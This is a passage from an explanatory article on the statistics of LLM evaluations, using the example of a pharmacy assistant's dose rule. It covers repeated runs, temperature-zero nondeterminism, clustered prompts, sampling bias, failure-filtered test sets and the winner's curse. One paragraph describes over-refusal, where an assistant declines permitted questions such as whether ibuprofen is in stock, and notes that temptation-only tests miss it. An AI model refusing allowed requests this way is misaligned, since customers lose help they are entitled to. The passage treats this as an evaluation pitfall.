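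Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval for paired data. Their model gives each system its own success rate and allows the two systems' answers to be correlated. They draw 10,000 possible combinations of rates and correlation and weight each one by how well it fits the results. In their simulations on small test sets, the interval had the right coverage, while the coverage of the non-Bayesian methods was far too low. Those methods were mainly the normal interval and the bootstrap, so the result is not evidence against Bonett–Price.

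In Arawjo's direct comparison on artificial data, Bonett–Price had coverage of 98% on average and 92% at worst, while the Bayesian interval had 97% and 89%. Each worst case comes from only 300 simulated tests, so a gap of less than 3 points could be noise. Bonett–Price had fewer false alarms, but the Bayesian interval found more of the real differences (24% against 20%). On real benchmark data, the two had almost identical scores on a measure that combines width and coverage. Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method gets worse above about 125 items and that Bonett–Price runs much faster, though speed hardly matters here because even the slower method takes about five milliseconds.

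The choice of simulated cases explains much of the disagreement. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same distribution that their Bayesian method takes as its prior, which guarantees that a correctly calculated Bayesian interval has the right average coverage. When they tried cases in which the prior was wrong, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than normal ones. Arawjo looked at fixed rates and gave weight to the worst case, which favours cautious methods like Bonett–Price. For a developer with 20 to 100 test prompts, either a Bayesian or a Bonett–Price interval is defensible, and Bonett–Price is easier to calculate and check. The simulations do show that the normal interval and the ordinary bootstrap are poor choices when violations are rare.

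### Five runs of 20 test prompts

A developer with only 20 test prompts may run each one five times to get more data. The resulting 100 outputs provide less information than outputs from 100 different prompts would. If the assistant always refuses to state a dose for ibuprofen, the developer learns nothing about other questions by asking that one four more times.

The variance of a single result has two parts. The between-prompt variance, *B*, measures how much the probability of a violation differs from one test prompt to the next. The within-prompt variance, *W*, measures how much results vary when the same test prompt is run again. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the names data noise and prediction noise for the same two parts. With *n* test prompts and *K* runs of each, the variance of the average is

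(*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

More runs reduce only *W*. Once *W*/*K* is much smaller than *B*, further runs barely help, whereas more test prompts reduce both parts.

Miller works through a case in which each question's probability of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. Running each question twice reduces the variance by a third, running it four times reduces it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. With 20 questions, the standard error is 11.2 points for one run and 7.6 for five. A developer who treated the 100 answers from five runs as answers to 100 independent questions would report 5.0.

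The calculation is easier to apply with the intraclass correlation, *B*/(*B* + *W*), which is the share of the variance that lies between test prompts. It is 1/3 in Miller's example but may be much higher in practice. Arawjo ran six models five times each on nine benchmarks and reported a median of about 0.75. The table shows how many test prompts, each run once, would give as much information as 20 test prompts with repeated runs.

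| Runs per test prompt | Total outputs | Equivalent test prompts, correlation 1/3 | Equivalent test prompts, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| 5 | 100 | 43 | 25 |
| 10 | 200 | 50 | 26 |
| No limit | No limit | 60 | 27 |

At a correlation of 0.75, the developer's 100 outputs give only as much information as 25 independent ones. Running 100 different test prompts once each would cost the same to run and give four times as much information. Extra runs make sense mainly when good test prompts are hard to get, for example because a pharmacist has to write them.

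Repeated runs also don't tighten the bound from the rule of three very much. If five runs of 20 test prompts produce no violations, but each prompt gives the same result every time, the evidence is still 20 prompts and the upper bound on the violation rate is still 14%. Calculating 3/100 to claim a rate below 3% would wrongly treat the repeated runs as 100 independent prompts.

Extra runs help more in a paired comparison, because pairing removes the shared variance between prompts and the variation between runs makes up more of what is left. A developer should average the five results for each test prompt, subtract one system's average from the other's, and analyse the 20 differences. These differences are fractions, so McNemar's test no longer applies. Arawjo's software provides intervals for repeated runs, but the paper leaves their validation to later work, so the best interval for this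 case is still an open question.

### Variation at temperature zero

Developers can also try to eliminate *W* by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each fragment of text, to zero. The model then always chooses the most probable fragment, so the same input should always produce the same output, though in practice it often doesn't.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), following work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the order depends on how many users' requests a server processes together. The same test prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on how many other people are using the server. If the two most probable fragments are almost tied, this small change can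 reverse their ranking, and every later fragment then follows from a different beginning. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these changes and found them negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of the additions, but this slows the server. In one test from *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed reproducible output cut the whole batch's speed by 56%. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), server software has begun to offer a fixed order as an option. A developer who uses a model through a company's interface usually can't assume it is switched on.

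The variation can be large on small sets of hard questions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) varied the batch size, the number of processors and the numerical precision. On AIME 2024, a short set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of one small reasoning model's accuracy reached 12.6 points. It was below 3 points for two ordinary chat models on the same problems. Long chains of reasoning probably give a small difference more chances to grow.

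In safety tests, the wording of a response often varies without changing the verdict. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated its tests at temperature zero, and only 12% to 58% of responses were identical between repeats. The verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and the changes nearly cancelled out. At those rates, 20 test prompts would produce less than one changed verdict per repeat on average, which is small compared with the pharmacy's standard error of 12 points.

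Verdicts change more often at higher temperatures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, the number that starts the random choices. For 32% of the requests, the verdict changed at least once. This can't be compared with the 1.0% to 4.3%, because 20 attempts give a verdict far more chances to change than two. With a different LLM judge, the share was 27%. Under this second judge, the share of requests whose verdict changed between seeds at the same temperature rose from 5.1% to 23.6% as the temperature increased. A single run can therefore easily mislead about an individual test prompt, including any one of the pharmacy's six fixes.

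Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of answering each one correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0. *W* falls to zero, but *B* rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The noise that extra runs could have averaged out is now part of *B*, which extra runs can't reduce.

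Temperature zero can also bias the result. If the pharmacy's assistant would state a dose in 30% of conversations about some medicine, a test at temperature zero may record no violation for that question. The developer should test at the temperature the assistant will use with customers.

### Paraphrases and shared templates

Different test prompts can also repeat each other. Suppose the pharmacy's 20 test prompts are really five questions, each paraphrased four ways. A system that handles one version correctly will probably handle the other three correctly too. Statisticians call such a group a cluster, and measure the loss of information by the design effect,

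1 + (*m* − 1) × intraclass correlation

where *m* is the number of test prompts per cluster and the correlation is now the share of the variance that lies between clusters. With *m* = 4 and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5. Dividing 20 by 2.5 gives an effective sample size of 8. The standard error grows by the square root of 2.5, from 12 points to 19. In a paired comparison, the correlation that matters is that of the differences between the systems, which may be lower than that of either system's own results.

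*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made from templates by changing details such as the numbers. Each test had 100 problems, and a small mathematics model answered each problem 16 times. The tests differed only in how many templates the problems came from.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
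|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, because its formula uses only the number of problems. With ten templates, it missed the true value about half the time despite 1,600 answers. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so the design effect was 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, and the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

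Some shared sources matter less. Qiu also studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. The typical correlation between tasks from the same project was only 0.034. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation by about 25%. On reading tests, Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage multiplied the standard error by 1.1 on one benchmark and by 3.05 on another, DROP. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

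A developer can correct for clusters after the test by calculating a clustered standard error, as Miller recommends, or by resampling whole clusters. Both corrections need a fair number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors gave poor coverage on small test sets, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters did well (again on data generated from that model). In Qiu's tests with ten templates, resampling templates raised coverage from 51% to 85%. Taking the correlation from other data and widening the interval by the square root of the design effect gave coverage of 93% to 98%. The pharmacy could estimate the correlation from an earlier test, but with only five distinct questions, it would do better to write more.

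Small correlations also matter when the clusters are large. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as clusters, with an average of 859 questions each. The median correlation of the paired differences within subjects was only 0.001, but that nearly doubles the number of questions required. The fourth- and fifth-ranked models differed by 6.6 points, and without clustering, 432 questions would have been enough to resolve the gap. For this pair the correlation was 0.036, because the difference came largely from particular subjects. This raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the 12,032 in the benchmark. Accounting for clustering increased the number of unresolved gaps from four to six, and this pair was one of the two added.

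The count of six depends on how clusters are defined. Kotawala got five unresolved pairs after splitting each subject in half, and all nine after grouping questions by difficulty. Random groups left the count at four, as expected. Grouping by difficulty is the least convincing definition because it uses the models' results to form the groups.

Whether subjects should count as clusters also depends on the claim being tested. The adjustment treats the 14 subjects as a random sample of all possible subjects, which makes sense for a claim about knowledge in general but not for a claim about these 14 subjects in fixed proportions. Qiu found that on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ordinary intervals had a coverage of 58% when the mix of topics and difficulty levels changed from one test to the next, and 99% when the mix was fixed.

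The pharmacy's developer has to make the same distinction. If every version of the test includes five questions each about antibiotics, painkillers, blood thinners and insulin, because the claim is about those medicines, the four groups are part of the design and need no correction. But if the 20 test prompts come from a handful of sentence patterns the developer happened to think of, each pattern is a cluster. Customers will phrase their questions in many other ways, so the number of patterns matters more than the number of prompts.

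## How the choice of test prompts can favour one system

Testing more sentence patterns makes the pharmacy's result more precise, but all of the patterns may still differ from the way customers write. Once the developer specifies a population of messages, such as all questions about doses, the way they pick test prompts from it affects how well the results represent that population.

In a random sample, every message has the same chance of selection, as when the developer draws 200 dose questions at random from the chat logs. For a stratified sample, the developer divides the population into groups, draws at random within each one and weights the results by each group's share of the population. In a purposive sample, the developer picks test prompts for a reason, such as covering every class of medicine. A convenience sample uses whatever prompts are at hand, such as an old benchmark or questions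 that colleagues think of in a meeting.

Standard errors and confidence intervals describe the whole population only if the sample is random or stratified, and such samples are uncommon. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used some random sampling, 7.0% used only random sampling, and 12.3% used only convenience samples. They give the example of reusing questions from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

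Suppose 40% of customers' dose questions are direct ("How much ibuprofen can I take?") and 60% are indirect ("I've had two already, is one more OK?"). The system prompt reduces violations by 25 percentage points on direct questions and has no effect on indirect ones, so the true reduction is 0.4 × 25 = 10 points. A developer who tests 50 questions of each kind and averages the results will get about 12.5 points. Weighting the direct results by 40% and the indirect results by 60% gives the correct 10 points.

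### Test prompts that match the system prompt

A developer who has just written the rule will think mostly of direct questions, which biases the estimate, as in the first section's example, where it was 25 points instead of 10. A colleague who hasn't read the system prompt would probably write a better mix, and a random sample from the chat logs would be better still. Even logs have gaps, since customers who got poor answers to indirect questions may have stopped asking them.

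The mix of questions also affects scores and rankings on ordinary benchmarks. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared several ways of sampling benchmark questions. A model's accuracy varied with the sampling method alone, over an average range of 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean. In more than half of the comparisons between sampling methods, a model's rank changed significantly.

Bias can also come from the examples in the system prompt. Many system prompts include sample requests with good answers, and a test prompt that repeats one of them tests only whether the model can copy an answer it has just read. Suppose the pharmacy's system prompt contains four such examples, which the developer took from the plain model's known failures, and all four reappear among the 20 test prompts. If they account for four of the six fixes, the other 16 test prompts contain two fixes and one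 new violation, so the violation rate on those 16 drops by about 6 percentage points instead of 25.

Similarly, *Line Goes Up?* (2025) explains that a model trained on example problems from a benchmark can learn patterns specific to that benchmark and score higher without reasoning any better. This matters less when both systems use the same underlying model, because both have had the same training, but it can decide the result when the baseline is a different model. A text search will find exact copies of a system prompt's examples among the test prompts, but someone has to read the test prompts to find paraphrases.

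Some developers test only requests that tempt the assistant to break the rule. The pharmacy's assistant would get a perfect score on such a test if the system prompt made it refuse every question about medicines, including whether ibuprofen is in stock. Without ordinary requests, the test can't detect over-refusal, which means declining a request that the rules allow.

### Keeping the prompts on which the baseline failed

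A test set built from past failures, as Anthropic's guide suggests for early development, favours the new system even if it is no better. This happens because of regression to the mean, in which a result selected for being extreme is usually less extreme the next time.

Suppose the developer starts with 200 test prompts. The plain model has a 20% chance of violating the rule on each of 100 prompts and a 60% chance on each of the other 100, so its average violation rate is 40%. If the developer runs each prompt once, the model should violate the rule on about 20 of the easier prompts and 60 of the harder ones. The developer keeps the roughly 80 prompts that produced violations and discards the rest.

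If the developer runs the same plain model on the 80 test prompts again, it should violate the rule on 0.2 × 20 = 4 prompts from the easier group and 0.6 × 60 = 36 from the harder group, or 40 in total. The violation rate falls from 100% to 50%, although the model has not changed. Some of the 80 prompts were hard, but others were easier ones on which the model had been unlucky the first time.

A developer who added a useless system prompt before the second run would therefore conclude that the prompt had halved violations. A significance test would not reveal the mistake, because with 40 violations gone and no new ones, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of about two in a trillion.

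*Beat the AI* (2020) measured this effect on reading-comprehension questions. People wrote the questions, and the researchers kept only those that a particular model answered incorrectly, so that model necessarily scored zero. The researchers then retrained each of three models ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the training examples. On the development questions, the retrained copies gave exactly the right answer 10.7%, 15.7% and 19.7% of the time. Retraining changes more than running the same model again would, so these gains also reflect small differences between the copies.

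*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very difficult questions, accepted an exact-answer question only if every model on a panel that included GPT-4o and o1 got it wrong. The paper notes that later runs still produced low but non-zero scores, partly because the models' answers vary.

Choosing questions that the baseline answered correctly inflates the baseline's score. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the 198 science questions in the test GPQA Diamond are those that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The experts' score on these questions is therefore 100%, compared with 65% on the full set of 448. To compare a model with experts fairly on GPQA Diamond, researchers would need to test new experts.

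### Why rerunning the baseline is not enough

Running both systems again on the selected test prompts removes only part of the bias. In the example, it corrects the baseline's rate from 100% to 50%, but the 80 prompts still over-represent the kinds of prompt the baseline handles badly.

Suppose another system also has a violation probability of 0.2 on half of the original 200 prompts and 0.6 on the other half, but its hard prompts are unrelated to the baseline's. The two systems are equally safe overall. On the 80 selected prompts, the new system still produces 32 violations (40%), while the baseline produces 40 (50%). The new system therefore looks 10 points better, and running both systems more times would measure that gap more precisely without removing the bias.

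The size of the error can be calculated. A test prompt *x* enters the selected set with probability *p*₀(*x*), so the baseline's average rate in a rerun is the average of *p*₀(*x*)² divided by the average of *p*₀(*x*). If both systems have the same average rate *m* on the full set, their expected rates on the selected prompts are

Baseline, rerun: *m* + *r*(1 − *m*)

Other system: *m* + *ρ*(1 − *m*)

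The rerun leaves a false difference of (*r* − *ρ*)(1 − *m*), where *r* is the baseline's intraclass correlation (the share of its variance that lies between test prompts) and *ρ* is the correlation between the two systems' results. This difference is zero if the two systems have the same weak spots. The table assumes an average rate of 40% and unrelated weak spots (*ρ* = 0).

| Intraclass correlation | Baseline, selecting run | Baseline, rerun | Other system | False difference after rerun (points) |
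|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (the example) | 100% | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| 1/3 | 100% | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 85% | 40% | 45 |

A rerun helps less when the baseline's results are more consistent. Arawjo's median intraclass correlation on real benchmarks was about 0.75. But two systems built on the same model will usually fail on many of the same prompts, which reduces the bias. If the correlation between the systems is 0.5, which is the middle of the range Anthropic reported for leading models, the false difference in the last row falls from 45 points to 15.

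Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, ten times each on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The successor's accuracy was only 1.6 points higher. Cacioli excluded the questions that both models always got right or always got wrong, then counted those on which accuracy had changed by more than random variation could easily explain. Of the 454 remaining questions that the old model answered correctly at most 20% of the time, accuracy rose on 163 and fell on none. Of the 187 that it answered correctly at least 80% of the time, accuracy rose on none and fell on 105.

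A developer who tested only the old model's failures would have reported a large improvement with no losses. Part of this pattern is unavoidable in any test set made from a baseline's failures, because accuracy that starts near zero has little room to fall.

Companies publish results from such test sets. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.4's individual claims are 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's. OpenAI doesn't say which model made those errors. If it was GPT-5.2, choosing prompts this way probably accounts for some of the 33%, even if OpenAI generated new answers from both models. If it was an older model, the bias favours whichever of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 is less similar to that model.

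A developer can reduce the bias by treating both systems alike, keeping every test prompt on which either one failed and then rerunning both. In the example with 200 prompts, each system would then have a violation rate of about 44%. Both rates are still above the true 40%, but the false difference between the systems is gone. The difference disappears completely here because the two systems' violation probabilities vary in the same way, which may not be true of real systems.

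### Test sets filtered against one model

Researchers use similar filters to make benchmarks harder. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues examined how this affects the rankings of 18 models on four language-understanding datasets. For each model in turn, they trained many simple classifiers on that model's internal representations of the questions and removed the questions the classifiers usually got right. They then tested separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

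The filtered sets were much harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full version of one dataset, but none scored above 45% after the researchers filtered it with the strongest model. The ranking also depended on which model they used as the filter. Almost every model fell in the ranking when it was the filter, often by several places, and none rose.

Phang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes in ranking were probably noise, because on two of the datasets the strongest filters left all the scores in a narrow range. But noise can't explain why the filtering model so consistently fell in the rankings. The models are old and much smaller than current ones, but the cause is the same as in the pharmacy example.

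Selecting prompts that a model fails can also preserve grading mistakes. If a question's official answer is wrong, models that answer correctly are marked wrong, so the filter keeps the question. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible official answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected version of the exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). Similarly, in a safety test, a developer who keeps the prompts the baseline failed also keeps those where the detector wrongly flagged the baseline's harmless output as a violation.

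Removing the questions that one model can guess may leave many that another model can guess. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges and showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the four possible answers without the question. Ovcharov removed every question that Haiku guessed correctly in at least five of eight random orderings of the answers. Haiku guessed 20.4% of the remaining 8,128 questions correctly, below the 25% expected by chance, while GPT-5.6 guessed 51.5% correctly.

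Ovcharov tested 18 models that were not used in the filtering, and only four, including GPT-5.6, guessed much better than chance. It would still be a mistake to use this set to compare Haiku's guessing with another model's, because the filter removed the questions that Haiku could guess. A developer makes the same mistake by discarding test prompts that the new system fails.

Benchmarks differ in how much they disclose about their filters. *ARCH-B* (2026) tested four named models on 2,200 candidate questions and selected for manual review the 1,013 that at most two models got right. The four models averaged 36% on those questions in the screening run. Regression to the mean would make that score too low to use as their baseline. *HumanSightBench* (2026) doesn't name its screening models and says the effect on rankings is unknown.

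*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical-safety benchmark, checked for filtering bias by comparing three models from other families with 15 from the five families whose models had done the filtering. It attributes the large difference in safety scores to the strength of the Claude and GPT models rather than to the filter, but three comparison models are too few to separate the two explanations.

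### Dropping test prompts after seeing the results

Suppose the pharmacy's developer looks at the one new violation, decides that no customer would phrase a question that way, and removes the test prompt. That leaves six fixes and no new violations. The p-value falls from 0.125 to 0.031, and the measured drop in the violation rate grows from 25 percentage points to 32. The developer may be right about the phrasing, but hasn't checked the prompts behind the six fixes for equally odd phrasing.

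Excluding very few results can change a close ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) studied rankings based on votes between two models' answers and searched for the votes whose removal would change the order. In one case, removing three votes, or 0.005% of the total, changed which models were in the top five. MT-bench was more robust, and changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. These are worst cases, and removing votes at random would rarely have the same effect. But a developer who looks for flaws only in unwelcome results removes prompts selectively, which can change the ranking more than random removal would.

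Larger differences between systems are usually less sensitive to the choice of questions. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, re-ranked models using only questions that showed little unexpected difference between model families. The new rankings had a rank correlation of between 0.90 and 0.95 with those from the full benchmarks, although some nearly tied models changed places. They recommend checking that a gap of less than one point holds when the mix of questions changes before interpreting it.

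Choosing the questions that best separate the models can make a ranking less stable. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) scored models under 26 evaluation configurations, and four different models each came first in at least one. The average number of different winners rose to 5.1 with random subsets of 100 questions, and to 5.7 with the 100 questions that best separated the models.

Some exclusions don't affect the comparison. *FUSE* (2026), which compares methods for picking the best of 50 answers to a question, leaves out questions where all 50 answers are wrong. Every method fails on those questions, so removing them raises all the scores but doesn't change the methods' ranking. Other exclusions are necessary because the questions are broken. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reduces 228 physics questions to 79 and reports how many were removed at each step.

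*Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) recommends that benchmark creators fix and publish their selection rules before evaluating any models, because someone could otherwise adjust the settings until the subset favours a particular model. If a problem is found only after a test, someone who doesn't know the results should decide which test prompts to remove. The developer should then report the results with and without those prompts.

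### What hard test sets can show

Random samples are bad at finding rare failures. If the pharmacy's assistant breaks the rule on one message in 1,000, then 300 random messages have only a 26% chance of revealing a violation. If a pharmacist can write test prompts that cause the same violation 10% of the time, 30 of those prompts have a 96% chance of revealing it. One confirmed violation proves that the failure is possible, however the developer found the prompt.

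A hard test set can't show how often a model fails in normal use. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) built its benchmark by generating questions in rounds and saving those that drew a biased answer from a target model. The goal was 50 questions per model for each attribute, such as race. A model that is rarely biased can still fill that quota if it is given more rounds than one that is often biased. The researchers also note that many of the questions they left out were good ones that happened not to produce a biased answer.

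Comparing systems on hard test sets is also difficult. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, began mainly as a way to find weaknesses, but developers now also use its success rates to compare systems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such a rate has a clear meaning only for a stated distribution of requests and a stated definition of success. They liken comparing rates that differ in either respect to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

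A hard test set can support a comparison if neither system influenced the choice of test prompts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept only factual questions that a group of openly released models all got wrong, and none of those models were among the commercial models it evaluated. Using separate models for filtering prevents regression to the mean in the evaluated models' scores, but a model with the same weaknesses as the filtering models is still at a disadvantage.

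Another option is to use early results only to decide what kind of questions to ask. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) tried 30 random questions from each of 11 benchmarks to find which benchmarks were neither too easy nor too hard. It excluded those results from the main analysis, which used all the questions from one chosen benchmark and random samples from two others. Similarly, if the pharmacy's developer noticed that the plain model often fails on indirect questions, they could draw new indirect questions at random from the chat logs and run both systems on them, rather than reusing the failures. The result would apply to indirect questions in general.

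## Picking the best of several system prompts

Even a random sample of test prompts gives a biased result if the developer uses it both to choose a system prompt and to report how well that system prompt works. Suppose the pharmacy's developer writes eight system prompts, and with each one the assistant complies with the rule on 60% of dose questions, the same rate as the plain model. The developer runs all eight on the same 20 test prompts and keeps the one with the highest score.

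Each score is 60% on average, with a standard error of 11 points. With any one system prompt, the chance that the model complies on at most 14 of the 20 test prompts is 0.874. If the eight scores are independent, the chance that all of them are that low is 0.874⁸, or 0.34, so the highest score is at least 75% about two times in three. On average, the highest score is 75.2%. The developer would announce that the new system prompt had cut violations from 40% to about 25%, even though it had no effect.

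Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It is regression to the mean again, with system prompts in place of test prompts. If all the candidates have the same true rate *p*, the winner's expected score is about

*p* + *κ* × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

where *n* is the number of test prompts and *κ* is the average value of the largest of several draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.42 for eight and 2.07 for 32. The table shows the winner's expected score when every candidate's true rate is 60%.

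| Candidates | 20 test prompts | 80 test prompts | 320 test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| 8 | 75% | 68% | 64% |
| 32 | 82% | 71% | 66% |

Quadrupling the number of test prompts halves the excess, while adding candidates raises it more and more slowly. The table somewhat overstates the problem, because system prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same test prompts. Shared failures move all the scores together, so they don't help any one candidate win. If the correlation between candidates is 0.5, the best of eight scores about 71% on 20 test prompts instead of 75%.

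Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. In the model of Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the winner's score overstates its true quality by

*κ* × *e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the candidates' true rates and *e* is the standard error of each score. Suppose the eight true rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 20 test prompts, the winner would score 77% on average and have a true rate of 63%. With 320, it would score 68% and have a true rate of 66%. The larger test finds a better system prompt and exaggerates its quality less. Picking the highest scorer is sensible in both cases, but the winning score is a poor estimate of what customers will get.

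### A fresh test set

The luck that helped the winner on the first 20 test prompts doesn't carry over to new ones. If the developer tests only the chosen system prompt and the plain model on a new set, a useless system prompt again has an expected score of 60%, however many candidates it beat. The new result still has random error, so the new set has to be large enough to detect the difference that matters.

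A fresh set works only once. If a developer dislikes the result, edits the system prompt and retests it on the same set, they have started to select on that set too.

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse on small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model saw its current instructions and four questions it had got wrong, then wrote four new versions. A program kept the best version if it beat the current one on a selection set, which was the same in every round. Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on 600 other questions. With 16 questions in the selection set, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points too high, depending on the task and model. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points too high.

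On a task of sorting banking queries, the score on 16 selection questions rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is within the noise. The gap was just as large when a newer model started from instructions that were already good. Its scores on 16 selection questions rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while its real accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With GEPA, a popular program for optimising instructions, the internal validation score on the banking task rose by 18.8 points and real accuracy by 1.2. The GEPA paper reports results on separate test sets.

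Hu and Tang also tested a simple remedy by scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 questions not used for selection. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many real gains, and they estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

Larger selection sets produce smaller errors, but these can still change a decision. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned instructions for 11 openly released models on mathematics and law questions. They compared the winner's score on the questions used to pick it with a reference score, a weighted average over all the shortlisted candidates with nearly equal weights. The winner's score was higher by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average. With one of the two tuning methods, the two scores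 agreed in only 36 of 88 cases on whether tuning had beaten the default instructions. Some of the gap, though, reflects the best candidate's real advantage over the average one rather than error.

### Eight system prompts on 120 support tickets

Arawjo's demonstration shows how little a developer can learn from 20 test items about which system prompt is best. A small model, Gemma 3 1B, sorted 120 customer-support tickets into categories under eight system prompts. One was a bare instruction, and others added a role, definitions, worked examples or a request to reason step by step. Arawjo treated the results on all 120 tickets as the truth, then repeatedly drew 20 tickets at random to see what a developer would have concluded from them.

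A developer who picked the system prompt with the highest score would have chosen a suboptimal one in 43% of 5,000 draws. That is much better than picking at random, and some of the wrong choices may have been nearly as good as the best. But the developer couldn't tell which draws led to a wrong choice. In one draw, the scores ranged from 35% to 65%, but the 95% intervals for the lowest and highest scores overlapped (18% to 57% and 43% to 82%).

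Eight system prompts make 28 pairs to compare. With Bonett–Price intervals widened to allow for all 28 comparisons, Arawjo could rule out the worst system prompt in only 3% of 20-ticket draws, and almost no other differences were significant. With 80 tickets, this rose to 97%, and the method also ruled out about two of the other seven prompts. It never rejected the true winner in 1,500 draws. Bootstrap intervals with the same widening looked more decisive, but with 20 tickets, at least one of the 28 intervals missed the true difference about 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% for Bonett–Price.

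The 97% is probably too optimistic for 80 new tickets. Arawjo drew the 80 from the same 120 tickets whose results served as the ground truth, and a sample of two thirds of the tickets can't differ much from the full set. If no ticket appeared twice in a draw, the sampling error was only about 58% of what 80 new tickets would give. Even with this smaller error, 80 tickets were enough only to eliminate the weakest candidates, and several system prompts remained statistically tied.

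### Tuning by hand

Developers usually write one system prompt, read the outputs that broke the rule, change a sentence and run the test again, rather than formally comparing eight prompts. If they keep the changes that raise the score, they are also picking the best of several candidates, but nobody has counted them. Those candidates include drafts they abandoned after glancing at a few outputs.

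Arawjo warns about the same habit in people who build LLM judges and compares it to p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Adjusting the judge's instructions after looking at even a few disagreements makes the judge fit those examples too well.

Editing a system prompt after reading its failures on the test set adds a bias that the winner's curse formula leaves out. Suppose the assistant states a dose of warfarin in response to one test prompt, and the developer adds "including blood thinners such as warfarin" to the rule. The edit fixes that test prompt, so running it again will confirm the improvement, but the edit may not help with questions about insulin. Hu and Tang avoided this problem in their main experiment by taking the failures they showed the model from a separate pool. Their errors of 13 to 20 points therefore came from selection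 alone, and a developer who reads failures from the test set could see larger errors.

Edits also become less likely to help as a system prompt improves. When Hu and Tang's newer model started from good instructions for classifying questions, only 5% of its rewrites improved real accuracy. Most apparent improvements late in a long tuning process may therefore be luck. Developers can still read failures to learn what to fix, as long as they use a development set and don't look at the final test prompts.

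Hidden tuning has misled researchers before. By 2021, papers were reporting that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples, but many of the researchers had used a much larger set of labelled examples to choose the wording of the instructions. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested nine models, including GPT-3, without that help. For each of 41 kinds of factual question, they had about 12 candidate wordings and only five examples for choosing among them.

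Wordings chosen using five labelled examples were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For most model sizes, the chosen wording beat a random one only about 56% of the time. The 5-to-7-point gap may be a little too large, because Perez and colleagues appear to have used the same examples to identify the best wording and to score it. Developers should report how many labelled examples they used to tune a system prompt, since someone with only five would probably get a worse result.

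### Correcting for many comparisons

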